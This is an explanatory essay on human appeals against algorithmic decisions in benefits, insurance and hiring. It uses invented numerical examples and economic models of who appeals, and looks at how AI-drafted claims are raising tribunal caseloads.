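# Human appeals against algorithmic decisions: when a further review tier helps and when it weakens the incentive to contest

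## How an automated decision with an appeal stage works

An appeal against an algorithmic decision is a request by the affected person for a human to re-examine an outcome that a computer system produced or helped produce. Governments, insurers, lenders, employers and online platforms use such systems to decide who receives a benefit, which treatments an insurer pays for, which job applicants go forward and which posts stay online. Many of these organisations offer human review, through anything from a button below a takedown notice to a formal procedure with deadlines and several levels. Appeals give people a hearing and can correct mistakes. How many they correct depends on who appeals, what the reviewer can find out, and how the organisation responds to the prospect of having its work checked.

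The *first decision* is the outcome under appeal, whether an algorithm made it alone or a human signed off on it. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months through a system that let them skip the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to company documents. Legal definitions treat such cases differently. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Canada's federal rules also cover systems that merely assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

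### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for an income-tested benefit four months after losing her job, and the official register still lists her old salary. The system reads the register and computes a score that does not meet the threshold. At this point the organisation knows its rules, its threshold and the data it used, but not that the data are out of date. The applicant, who knows she has no salary, does not know what the register contains or that it settled her case. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which maps a Dutch decision-support tool, describes a similar hypothetical failure, in which registry data are out of date and the caseworker who makes the final decision misses the problem.

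The organisation should then give the person affected notice of the decision, including whether an algorithm had a part in it and how to challenge it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller, in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), cite reports of US state governments that failed to give notice, gave inadequate explanations or did not say how to appeal. Applicants refused a Canadian visa often cannot tell whether automated sorting was used on their file, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

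A person's ability to appeal also depends partly on the reasons given for the decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), by the same three researchers, proposes Australian administrative law as a model. Under that law, a statement of reasons contains the findings on material facts, the evidence behind them and the grounds for the decision. The benefit applicant could spot the error at once if the statement gave her supposed income and its source, whereas a bare refusal would leave her guessing. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes the same point about job candidates, who have nothing specific to dispute if they hear only that an opaque system rejected them. Twelve teachers in Houston won a court case on such grounds. Their school district had used a statistical score to end teachers' contracts, and the company behind the score would not release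 its method.

The organisation controls how much the applicant learns at this stage and may prefer that she learn little. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations can use familiar grounds for secrecy, such as trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system, to hide self-serving design choices. Even a full explanation can mislead. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns against justifications composed after the fact to discourage appeals, and notes that human-written explanations have the same weakness.

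The applicant now decides whether to appeal. She has to know that she can, think it worth the trouble, and expect an answer. Lyons and colleagues report that of the 519 social media users Sarah Myers West surveyed about content moderation, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no response. If the benefit applicant appeals, she can send in her termination letter, which gives the organisation a fact it did not have. An appeal differs from what computer scientists call recourse in the narrow sense, where the person accepts the decision as correct and looks for something to change in her circumstances, such as a larger deposit, that would alter the next decision.

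A human reviewer then opens the case. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that the reviewer should have access to all the data and original facts that the system used, consider any evidence the affected person adds, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who has only the register entry has no more information than the system had and will probably confirm the refusal, whereas one who also has the termination letter can see that the two documents conflict.

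The result of a successful appeal depends on the reviewer's powers. In Australia, a merits reviewer can replace the decision with a new one, while a court on judicial review can only assess whether the process was lawful and send the case back to the original decision-maker. Either way, the organisation learns that one record was wrong, but not which other applicants had equally outdated records and did not appeal.

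### Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants

A *wrongful refusal* is one that the decision-maker's own rules, correctly applied to the true facts, would not support. This excludes refusals that correctly apply a harsh rule. The person refused may have a good complaint against the rule, but an appeal reviewer who applies it will find no error. A *wrongful grant* is a decision to give someone a benefit, a loan or a visa that the organisation's rules do not allow.

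Organisations seldom suffer equally from the two types of error. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, at least until someone objects. Cofone and Strandburg suggest examining a system's error profile (how its errors are spread across groups of people) and whether the errors are concentrated in one type of outcome. They treat an uneven pattern as a possible sign that the decision-maker has put its own interests first, and would have it trigger further disclosure.

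Appeals normally correct only wrongful refusals, because for most benefits, claims and loans, nobody with standing to appeal has a motive to report a wrongful grant. The exceptions are decisions where one person's gain is another's loss. A patient who loses a place on a transplant list may contest the ranking that put someone else ahead, and the target of an abusive post may object when a platform leaves it up.

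US disability benefits show how many errors in applicants' favour can stay hidden from appeals, although human examiners in state agencies make the first decisions there. Federal law requires officials to check at least half of the favourable decisions before they take effect. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal year 2024 counts 354,496 reviewed allowances, of which reviewers returned 14,616 for correction. The agency projected that about 5,700 of these would become denials. Appeals would not have uncovered these cases, because applicants have no reason to contest a favourable decision. Once denied, they do have a reason to appeal, and the agency expects only about 3,200 of the denials to stand, so about 2,500 people will probably win their benefits back.

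Organisations can also learn about wrongful grants from what happens afterwards. A lender sees which borrowers default, but not how the people it turned away would have repaid. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) models hiring by a firm that learns the true quality of only the applicants it accepts. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much one can still infer about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when it arises. An organisation can therefore discover bad loans and bad hires in the ordinary course of business, but may not find out about a wrongful refusal unless the person appeals.

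### Where a human review can sit

In some systems, a person reviews every decision, or at least every refusal, before it goes out. In others, a person re-examines a decision only if somebody appeals, and this re-examination is the *appeal review*. The ICO uses "human involvement" for a person's role in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review that the affected person requests afterwards.

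Real processes often combine the two. WISeR, a trial that began in January 2026 in six US states, uses technology companies to screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the process aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal. The doctor who made the request can resubmit it as often as needed and can ask to discuss the case with a fellow clinician. A formal appeal comes later, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that it is open only to a provider who has performed the service and submitted a claim. The provider must therefore treat the patient without knowing who will pay before it can appeal.

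Canada's visa system divides the work in a similar way. According to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note from the immigration department (IRCC), the department's tools approve the eligibility part of some simple applications and cannot make or recommend refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), an academic study of the system, reports that the department says officers do not see the tool's analysis. Both designs direct human attention to refusals, where it protects applicants. If the Canadian tool wrongly finds an applicant eligible, no officer checks that finding at that step, and the applicant will not ask for a review.

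A *further review tier* is a stage that an organisation adds to a process which already has an appeal review. It can be a *routine check*, which examines decisions before they go out, without anyone having complained, and so can help people who would never have appealed. The disability reviews just described are a routine check on grants. The hiring tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* has a mode that works as a routine check on refusals, in which rejections that look biased go to a human before they become final. A further tier can also be a second appeal, open only to people whose first appeal failed, as when an Australian applicant loses an internal review and turns to an outside tribunal. Either kind may also change how people and reviewers behave, so an extra tier does not necessarily reduce errors.

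### The case for review only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) make the fullest argument for involving humans only when somebody appeals. They write mainly about medicine and take court appeals as their model. They first argue that this lowers costs, because a small number of experts can support a very large number of decisions if only some people appeal. They also argue that a human at the initial stage often makes decisions worse, by bringing in bias or by being less consistent than the algorithm. Experimental evidence gives some support to concern about human sign-off. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants who saw an incorrect AI assessment before giving their own judgment were less accurate than those who judged first. This finding also raises a concern about appeals, because an appeal reviewer usually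 knows what the system concluded.

They also argue that appeals can reveal missing variables as well as individual mistakes, because people know things about their own cases that the system's designers never thought to record. Psychologists call a rare but decisive fact a "broken-leg cue", after an example in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. Cohen and colleagues give a transplant example in which an algorithm sensibly accounts for the distance between donor and recipient, but a patient in Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a human reviewer might find an exception justified. Appeals also give people a voice and leave room for moral considerations that are hard to automate.

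People subject to such decisions may need persuading to favour review on appeal. Three of the researchers behind the proposal examined these preferences with another colleague in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, 2023). They asked 295 people to imagine a bank loan application and found a preference for human oversight before the decision. In a second study with 974 participants, they explained that such oversight could also turn a favourable result into an unfavourable one. This shifted preferences slightly towards review on appeal.

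UK law has moved in a similar direction. The UK government says that organisations can now make solely automated decisions in more circumstances, if people can challenge them and obtain human intervention. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026.

This process can produce both savings and accurate decisions only if most people do not appeal but those who are wrongly refused do. There is reason to doubt that the wrongly refused will appeal. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and PBS, the public broadcaster, reported that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them. Many of those denials may have been correct, so the figure does not show how many errors went unchallenged, but it does show how few denials a reviewer would have seen. According to the ProPublica investigation, as quoted in Rivet Health's *What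 do you do when Cigna automatically denies claims?*, Cigna itself estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a refusal from its rapid system.

Cohen and colleagues warn that an appeal route may go unused, or serve mainly the well-resourced, and suggest free "appeal assistants" or even payments to people who win. They also discuss fees and penalties to limit frivolous appeals, which would instead discourage people from appealing. They concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the designs.

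Even a careful reviewer would miss some faults. One health algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so recommended fewer resources for Black patients than for others who were just as ill, a pattern that is hard to see in any single file. Cohen and colleagues propose pooling appealed cases to find such patterns, while Lyons and colleagues think an audit may suit the task better. Professional baseball has the same problem with the roles reversed, since an umpire calls the pitch and an automated system checks the call only when a player challenges it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) notes that participants therefore see only some of the disagreements between human and machine.

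### A numerical case

Some invented figures make the assumption easier to examine. An organisation issues 10,000 refusals a year, of which 1,000 are wrongful. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual programme. Four quantities matter:

- The *participation rate*, *a*, is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal.
- The *detection rate*, *q*, is the probability that a review establishes the right answer in a case. Here it is 0.8.
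- The *stake*, *d*, is what the person gains from a reversal. Here it is 1,000, in any currency.
- The *appeal cost*, *c*, is what appealing costs the person in money, time and effort. Here it is 50.

A wrongly refused person who appeals has a 0.8 chance of gaining 1,000 and pays 50 either way, so the appeal is worth 750 on average (0.8 × 1,000 − 50). If all wrongly refused people knew these figures and acted on them, they would all appeal and *a* would be 1. In general, appeals correct 1,000 × *a* × *q* wrongful refusals a year.

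The table compares this with a human review of every refusal. It assumes that reviewers are equally good in both arrangements and that only wrongly refused people appeal. It leaves out reviewers' mistakes about people who were rightly refused.

| Arrangement | Human reviews | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every refusal | 10,000 | 800 | 200 |
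| Review on appeal, *a* = 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Review on appeal, *a* = 0.5 | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| Review on appeal, *a* = 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 920 |

If everyone who is wrongly refused appeals, reviewing only the appeals corrects as many errors as reviewing every refusal, with a tenth of the work. If only one in ten of them appeals, 920 errors remain. The *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals that end in a reversal, is 80 per cent in all three appeal rows, so a manager who watched only that figure would not notice the difference in how many errors remain.

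## Estimating who will appeal

In the numerical case, between 200 and 920 wrongful refusals remained in place, depending only on what share of the people affected appealed. An organisation that relies on appeals to catch its mistakes therefore needs some idea of how large that share will be and what would raise or lower it.

Economists usually start by assuming that a person appeals if *p* × *d* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success she thinks she has, *d* is the stake and *c* is the appeal cost. Her estimate *p* can be very different from the detection rate *q*, which describes how well reviewers actually perform, but she acts on *p* because she usually has no way of knowing *q*.

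Suppose the same outdated salary record causes one applicant to lose a benefit worth 1,000 and another to lose a supplement worth 60. Both could prove the mistake with a termination letter, both correctly believe they have a 0.8 chance of success, and an appeal would cost each of them 50. The first applicant expects a net gain of 750. The second would spend 50 to gain 48 on average, so she does not appeal. If all 1,000 wrongful refusals in the numerical case had a stake of 60, nobody would appeal, and the applicants would lose 60,000 in total.

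| Stake | Average gain from appealing if *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 50 | Believed chance above which an appeal is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 5% |
| 300 | 190 | 17% |
| 100 | 30 | 50% |
| 60 | −2 | 83% |

A person with 1,000 at stake will appeal even if she thinks she will probably lose. With 60 at stake, she will appeal only if she is more confident of winning than the reviewers' actual performance justifies.

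Few people make this calculation explicitly, and some appeal on principle. The rule is still useful because it separates the reasons people don't appeal, which need different remedies. For example, a shorter form doesn't help someone who never heard about the decision.

### Knowing that there is something to contest

The rule applies only to people who know that an organisation has made a decision about them and that they can challenge it. A job applicant screened out by software may hear nothing. A claimant who is underpaid may assume that the amount is right. If 300 of the 1,000 wrongly refused people never find out that they can appeal, the participation rate cannot exceed 0.7, however much is at stake.

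People who do receive a letter may learn little from it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes the typical US refusal letter as boilerplate that cites obscure regulatory criteria. Claimants often do not know why the agency refused them, what evidence would help, or how appeals work. This affects both sides of the rule, because a claimant who cannot see the error will underestimate her chance of success and will also have to spend time finding out what to do. The article proposes that agencies use generative AI to write personalised explanations, but does not test the idea.

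The same article cites Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, who divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning, psychological and compliance costs. An organisation that estimates the burden of appealing from the time it takes to fill in its form counts only the compliance costs.

Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users shows that a notice alone may not be enough. According to Lyons and colleagues, some users said the platform had told them they could appeal but gave no instructions. Others appealed and received no reply, no resolution or no human involvement. Some of the people who did not appeal had expected no response, which is understandable given experiences like these. The survey is from before 2020, so it is a poor guide to what platforms do now.

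It also cannot supply a participation rate, because the 44 per cent of users who had appealed may include people whose posts did break the rules. An organisation can estimate its own rate with an audit, in which experts re-examine a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. If an audit of 500 refusals finds 50 wrongful ones, and 10 of those 50 people appealed, the best estimate of *a* is 0.2. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.3.

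### Expecting to lose

A person's believed chance of success depends on how likely she thinks it is that someone will look at the appeal properly, and that this person will then change the decision. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will read her letter, and a 40 per cent chance of a reversal if they do. She puts her overall chance at 4 per cent. With 1,000 at stake, the appeal seems to be worth 40, less than the 50 it would cost.

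Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model the decision to appeal in US civil and criminal cases. They take the individual litigant's perspective, whereas economists have mostly studied appeals as a way to correct errors or control how judges behave. They conclude that parties' beliefs about their chances of success are an important factor in whether they appeal. If parties are pessimistic enough, appeal courts will do little to correct errors or influence judges.

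An organisation may correct more errors by persuading people that an appeal can succeed than by investing in better reviewers. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 wrongly refused people think their chance of success is 3 per cent, while the other 400 think it is 50 per cent. If each person has 1,000 at stake and appeals only when they think their chance is above 5 per cent, only the 400 appeal, and reviewers with a detection rate of 0.8 correct 320 errors. If the organisation raises the detection rate to 0.95 but nobody hears about it, reviewers correct 380. If it keeps the same reviewers and persuades the other 600 that their chance is above 5 per cent, everyone appeals and reviewers correct 800.

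Persuading people who expect to lose to appeal works only where they underestimate their chances. If reviewers confirm nearly every refusal without looking at new evidence, these people are right, and the organisation has to improve the review before it can honestly encourage anyone to use it.

Hylton and Kim's model also includes the opportunity cost of the trial court's judgment, meaning what a party gives up by appealing instead of accepting the result. They find that this makes civil plaintiffs reluctant to appeal, but makes civil defendants and convicted criminal defendants more inclined to do so.

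An insurer could similarly discourage appeals by offering part of the money. Suppose it refuses a claim worth 1,000 but offers 400 if the claimant drops the matter. Without the offer, she would pay the 50 to appeal if she thought her chance of winning was above 5 per cent. With it, appealing also means giving up a certain 400, so she will appeal only if she thinks her chance is above 45 per cent. A claimant who thinks she has a 40 per cent chance would have appealed against the plain refusal, but will now take the 400. The insurer has still underpaid her by 600, and no reviewer will see the case.

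### What appealing costs, and who can afford it

Fees are only part of the burden of appealing. The applicant may also have to find old documents, wait on the telephone or take time off work. Delay matters too, because a benefit that arrives in six months is worth less to someone whose rent is due this week. An analyst can treat delay as either a smaller stake or a greater burden, and the effect on the decision to appeal is the same.

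Fear of retaliation can stop people from appealing even when they expect to win. Consider a delivery driver who believes he has a 0.8 chance of recovering a 1,000 deduction from his pay, for an expected gain of 800. He also thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the company will respond by giving him less work, which would cost him 8,000. This adds 800 to the original cost of 50, so the expected cost of appealing is 850 and he doesn't appeal. The fear affects his decision even if it is unfounded.

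These costs vary from person to person. Suppose two people each lose 300 to the same error and each believe they have a 0.8 chance of success, so an appeal is worth 240 to them before costs. One can upload a letter during her lunch break at a cost of 50. The other has to take an unpaid day off and pay for a translation, which costs her 260, so only the first appeals. An algorithm that makes mistakes equally often for both kinds of people will therefore leave more uncorrected mistakes among those who find it harder to appeal. An organisation that tests its system for fairness only before appeals will miss this difference.

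Court data provide some evidence that financial means affect which cases go to appeal. Seabury (2009), in *Case Selection After the Trial*, argues that when defendants cannot pay the damages in full, only those with a particularly strong position will reach an appeal court, while defendants who can pay are more willing to take a chance on a weak case. This fits the basic rule, because a defendant who could pay only 300 of a 1,000 award has less to gain from overturning it. Seabury tested the argument with survey data on verdicts in California and New York from 2001 to 2004, and found that the defendant's financial resources were an important factor. The defendants in his data were trying to avoid a payment, so the results are only indirect evidence about applicants seeking one.

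Together, these obstacles may have a large effect in US health insurance. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, people appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims. That figure does not show which obstacle mattered most or how many denials were wrong.

### What job seekers value in an appeal

People may want the right to appeal for reasons that have little to do with correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 US job seekers. Each participant made eight choices, each between two hiring systems whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. The systems differed in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30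 per cent), and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection, or an independent bias audit.

The option of a human re-review raised the probability that a participant chose a system by about 16 percentage points. An explanation and a human evaluation from the start each raised it by about 13 points, and a bias audit by about 7. Having a human make the final decision in the first place raised it by about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent.

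If participants valued an appeal only as a way to correct errors, they should have valued it more in systems that made more errors. In the numerical case, an appeal is worth 750 to a person who has been wrongly refused, so the option to appeal would be worth 75 to someone with a 10 per cent risk of wrongful refusal and 225 to someone with a 30 per cent risk. Choice probabilities do not translate directly into money, but one would expect them to rise at least somewhat with the error rate. Wang and colleagues found no clear change, and their statistical test indicated that any change across that range was smaller than 3 percentage points.

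One explanation is that people value being heard. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a process to be fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to affect the outcome. The basic rule leaves out this benefit. If being heard were worth 10 to the applicant who lost a supplement of 60, she would appeal, because 48 plus 10 is more than 50. Other explanations also fit the experiment. Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made many mistakes, or they may have taken an appeal route as a sign that a system performed better than its stated error rate.

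The results are a poor guide to how many rejected applicants would appeal. The choices were hypothetical, the re-review appeared to cost nothing, and participants were told nothing about how well it worked. An employer could therefore make its hiring system more acceptable by offering an appeal that hardly anyone uses. The details of the process probably matter more once people have to use it. In an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

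### AI tools that draft appeals

Chatbots can change every term in the rule at once by telling people they have a right to appeal, reducing the work involved, and giving an opinion on the chance of success. Some tools specialise in appeals. Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI* describes a free service that reads a patient's denial letter, searches the insurance policy and outside medical research, and drafts a customised appeal.

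According to IntuitionLabs, the companies behind these tools claim high success rates, over 80 per cent for Claimable and roughly 70 to 75 per cent for Counterforce Health, but it warns readers to treat the figures as marketing claims. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how much the tools helped, because the patients who used them may have had strong cases that would have succeeded with a handwritten letter. Measuring the tools' effect would require comparing the outcomes of similar refusals appealed with and without them.

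More independent information is available about volume, but most of it concerns employment claims and general complaints rather than appeals against algorithms. The best-documented example is the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. According to Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims*, the Commission received around 30,000 cases a year before 2023 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said in February 2026 that growing use of AI was the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase.

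iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that Hatcher also tried ChatGPT himself. It took less than ten minutes to prepare an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement, parts of which it had invented. Hatcher still saw a gain for access to justice, because a dismissed worker can find out within minutes that the Commission exists, what the criteria for a claim are, and that the deadline is 21 days.

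According to the Commission's August 2026 guidance, as summarised by Wolters Kluwer (2026), AI lowers the administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before lodging a claim. It also assesses their chance of success, which gives them more confidence to go ahead. But Lawyers Weekly reports the Commission's view that these tools can overstate both the chance of winning and the likely compensation. In Hatcher's test, ChatGPT suggested that he might receive 15,000 to 40,000 Australian dollars for a case that he thought had no reasonable prospects on the facts he had given it.

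The evidence that AI caused the increase is suggestive but incomplete. Hatcher relied partly on the style of the applications. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that research the Commission paid for found that about 40 per cent of respondents had used generative AI. This shows that the tools are common, but some of those people would have claimed anyway.

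The Commission is also unusually exposed to a fall in the cost of drafting. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026) notes that losing parties there rarely have to pay the other side's legal costs, so paperwork makes up much of the cost of a claim. In the courts of England and Wales, claimants usually have to pay a fee of between £35 and £10,000 first (National Law Review, *Managing AI Complaints*), which using a chatbot does not reduce.

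British public bodies report similar but smaller increases. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expected 228,600 new complaints in its current financial year, 15 per cent more than it had budgeted for. It named both AI and the cost of living as causes, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The leader of Enfield council in London said that more residents were using AI to challenge the council's decisions, with a marked rise in parking appeals, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which retells a Guardian report.

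None of these figures show whether more people are winning. Mondaq's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* describes an Australian case in which a dismissed worker pasted the decision against him into Google's AI and filed the nine grounds of appeal it produced. The Commission found that none of them was arguable. A single case is weak evidence of the general success rate, and the law firms that publicise such cases often represent employers. Someone with a good case can also file a badly argued appeal.

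Cheaper appeals could help where the stakes are small. If a chatbot reduces the cost of an appeal from 50 to 10, the applicant who lost a supplement of 60 now expects to gain 38 from appealing, and she will go ahead if she thinks her chance of success is above 17 per cent. But the lower cost could also attract appeals from the 9,000 people in the numerical case whom the organisation rightly refused. If a chatbot tells them that they have a 30 per cent chance, an appeal seems to be worth 18 to them, which is less than the old cost but more than the new one. Reviewers who received no appeals when the cost was 50 could then receive 10,000, of which nine in ten would be unfounded.

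People with good cases would have to wait in the same queue. Hatcher said weak cases had become harder to identify and dispose of quickly, which affected the Commission's ability to deliver quick and effective justice in strong ones. The Commission was already falling behind on its target of deciding cases within 12 weeks. If such delays grow long enough, they will offset some of the effort saved by easier drafting, and some wrongly refused people will again decide that an appeal is not worth the trouble.

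## Testing whether an appeal is evidence of an error

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell who is right. In the benefit case, the termination letter may look genuine while the register still shows a salary, and the employer may have closed, so the reviewer cannot ask them. The reviewer could then consider that the applicant took the trouble to appeal. If people who have lost their jobs usually appeal, and people who are still working usually don't, her appeal is itself a reason to believe her.

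Economists call an outcome *separating* if only wrongly refused people appeal, and *pooling* if some rightly refused people appeal too. The table in the numerical case assumed a separating outcome, but the rise in AI-drafted claims already makes that doubtful. The economic theory of appeals explains when separation is possible, and two experiments offer some evidence of how people behave.

### Fees that only the wrongly refused would pay

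Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that people who lose a case often know the decision was wrong when the tribunal does not, and that appeals make use of this knowledge. Appeals do this at low cost because the higher tribunal hears only some cases, whereas more thorough trials would cost more in every case. He uses the same argument to explain why the losing party, rather than the higher tribunal, chooses which decisions to reopen.

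The argument depends on people with bad cases not appealing, which Shavell proposes to achieve with a fee or subsidy. As Daughety and Reinganum (2000) summarise his result in *Appealing judgments*, only wrongly decided cases go to appeal if the appeal court is more accurate than the trial court and the fee or subsidy is set appropriately.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 refused people were wrongly refused, that a successful appeal is worth 1,000, and that reviewers decide every appeal and are right 80 per cent of the time. Before costs, an appeal is worth 800 on average to a wrongly refused person and 200 to a rightly refused one. If appealing costs 50, all 10,000 people appeal. If the organisation adds a fee of 200, wrongly refused people still gain 550 on average, but rightly refused people would lose 50. Only the wrongly refused then appeal, and reviewers correct 800 of the 1,000 errors.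 Any fee between 150 and 750 has the same effect. If appealing cost 900 before any fee or subsidy, nobody would appeal, and a subsidy of between 100 and 700 would attract only the wrongly refused.

*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2024) applies similar reasoning to academic journals. In its model, authors know whether their paper is good, but the journal sees only a noisy signal of quality and rejects papers that score below a threshold. A rejected author can have the paper evaluated afresh by accepting some burden, such as a fee, a delay or the work of writing a challenge. If good papers have an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and bad ones 20 per cent, only authors with good papers will challenge when the burden is between 20 and 80 per cent of what publication is worth to them. Below that range every rejected author challenges, and above it none do.

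Mu also considers how the option to challenge a decision affects the effort authors put into their papers. At a moderate price, it encourages more effort, because a good paper gets a second chance that is worth paying for. If challenges are very cheap, authors rely on them instead and may put in less effort than if they could not challenge at all. Mu does not test the model on data, but he cites a conference where scores changed after about 15 to 20 per cent of author rebuttals, with twice as many increases as decreases. This suggests that authors had something useful to add, but not that authors with good papers were more likely to write a rebuttal.

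### Schwartz's objection

In both models, reviewers ignore the fact that someone chose to appeal. In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Schwartz (1995) objected that Shavell had assumed judges "to behave as automatons", and argued that if judges behaved rationally, appeals would no longer separate wrong decisions from correct ones.

Suppose that the fee of 200 works and only wrongly refused people appeal. A reviewer who realises this should reverse every decision, including the 200 that look correct on the file. But once people notice that every appeal succeeds, all 9,000 rightly refused people will appeal too, because each can spend 250 and be certain of receiving 1,000. An appeal is then no longer evidence of an error, and reviewers have to go back to judging each case by its file.

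Shavell had anticipated this problem and proposed rules of procedure that would bar judges from considering the fact that someone appealed. Schwartz replied that a judge who wants to decide correctly would have a reason to break such a rule whenever it mattered. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) defended his assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial.

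According to Daughety and Reinganum, Shavell himself noted that no legal doctrine seems to forbid courts from treating the decision to appeal as evidence about the merits. However, courts do not generally do this, so his assumption describes their usual practice fairly well. A benefits office or an insurer could probably make its reviewers follow the same practice by writing it into their manual and checking a sample of their decisions.

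Schwartz also criticised Shavell for treating the cases that reach the trial court as fixed, while letting people choose whether to appeal. A more accurate first decision might discourage people from bringing weak claims. Leaving out this effect overstates the benefit of appeals relative to spending the same money on the first decision.

### What an unsure reviewer should do

In *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2005) let reviewers treat an appeal as evidence of an error. They then work out when separation survives, meaning that people appeal wrong decisions but not correct ones. In their model, a reviewer either discovers the right answer, with probability *q*, or learns nothing and knows it. Reviewers try to decide as many cases correctly as they can. The person who appeals knows whether the first decision was wrong.

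Suppose that reviewers always reverse when they are unsure. A rightly refused person then wins only if the reviewer fails to discover the truth, which has a probability of 1 − *q*. Her average gain from appealing is

(1 − *q*) × *d* − *c*

She stays away if this is negative, which is the case when

*q* > 1 − *c*/*d*

A wrongly refused person who appeals wins, because the reviewer either sees the error or, if unsure, reverses the refusal. If the condition holds, only wrongly refused people appeal, so unsure reviewers are right to reverse and no errors remain.

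In the numerical case, *c* is 50 and *d* is 1,000, so *q* would have to exceed 0.95, but it is only 0.8. A rightly refused person would gain 150 on average by appealing (0.2 × 1,000 − 50), so all 9,000 of them would appeal. If reviewers kept reversing whenever they were unsure, they would correct all 1,000 wrongful refusals but create 1,800 wrongful grants.

Reviewers facing those 10,000 appeals would do better to uphold the refusal when unsure. But rightly refused people would then have no chance of winning and would stop appealing. The remaining appeals would all come from wrongly refused people, so upholding the unclear refusals would be a mistake. Neither upholding nor overturning unclear refusals is a stable rule if reviewers respond to who appeals and people respond to what reviewers do. Schwartz doubted that his version of the problem had a stable outcome. Cameron and Kornhauser find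 one in their model, in which both sides choose partly at random.

Two conditions determine the mix:

- **Unsure reviewers have no reason to prefer one answer.** This requires equal numbers of good and bad cases among those they cannot resolve. Since all 1,000 wrongly refused people appeal, 1,000 of the 9,000 rightly refused people must appeal as well.
- **Rightly refused people have no reason to prefer appealing or staying away.** Their chance of meeting an unsure reviewer (0.2), multiplied by the chance that this reviewer reverses and by the 1,000 at stake, must equal the cost of 50. Unsure reviewers must therefore reverse a quarter of the time.

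Reviewers now handle 2,000 appeals. They establish that 800 of the wrongly refused people were right and cannot resolve the cases of another 200. They reverse a quarter of those 200, which brings the corrections to 850 and leaves 150 wrongful refusals. They also cannot resolve 200 of the appeals from rightly refused people, and they reverse a quarter of these, which creates 50 wrongful grants. The two kinds of error total 200. The overturn rate is 45 per cent, because 900 of the 2,000 appeals succeed.

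The table compares this outcome with others. It again assumes that every wrongly refused person appeals.

| What reviewers do when unsure | *q* | *c* | Appeals | Wrongful refusals left | New wrongful grants | Total errors | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uphold | 0.8 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| Always reverse | 0.8 | 50 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 28% |
| Reverse a quarter | 0.8 | 50 | 2,000 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 45% |
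| Reverse one in 40 | 0.8 | 5 | 2,000 | 195 | 5 | 200 | 40.5% |
| Always reverse | 0.96 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

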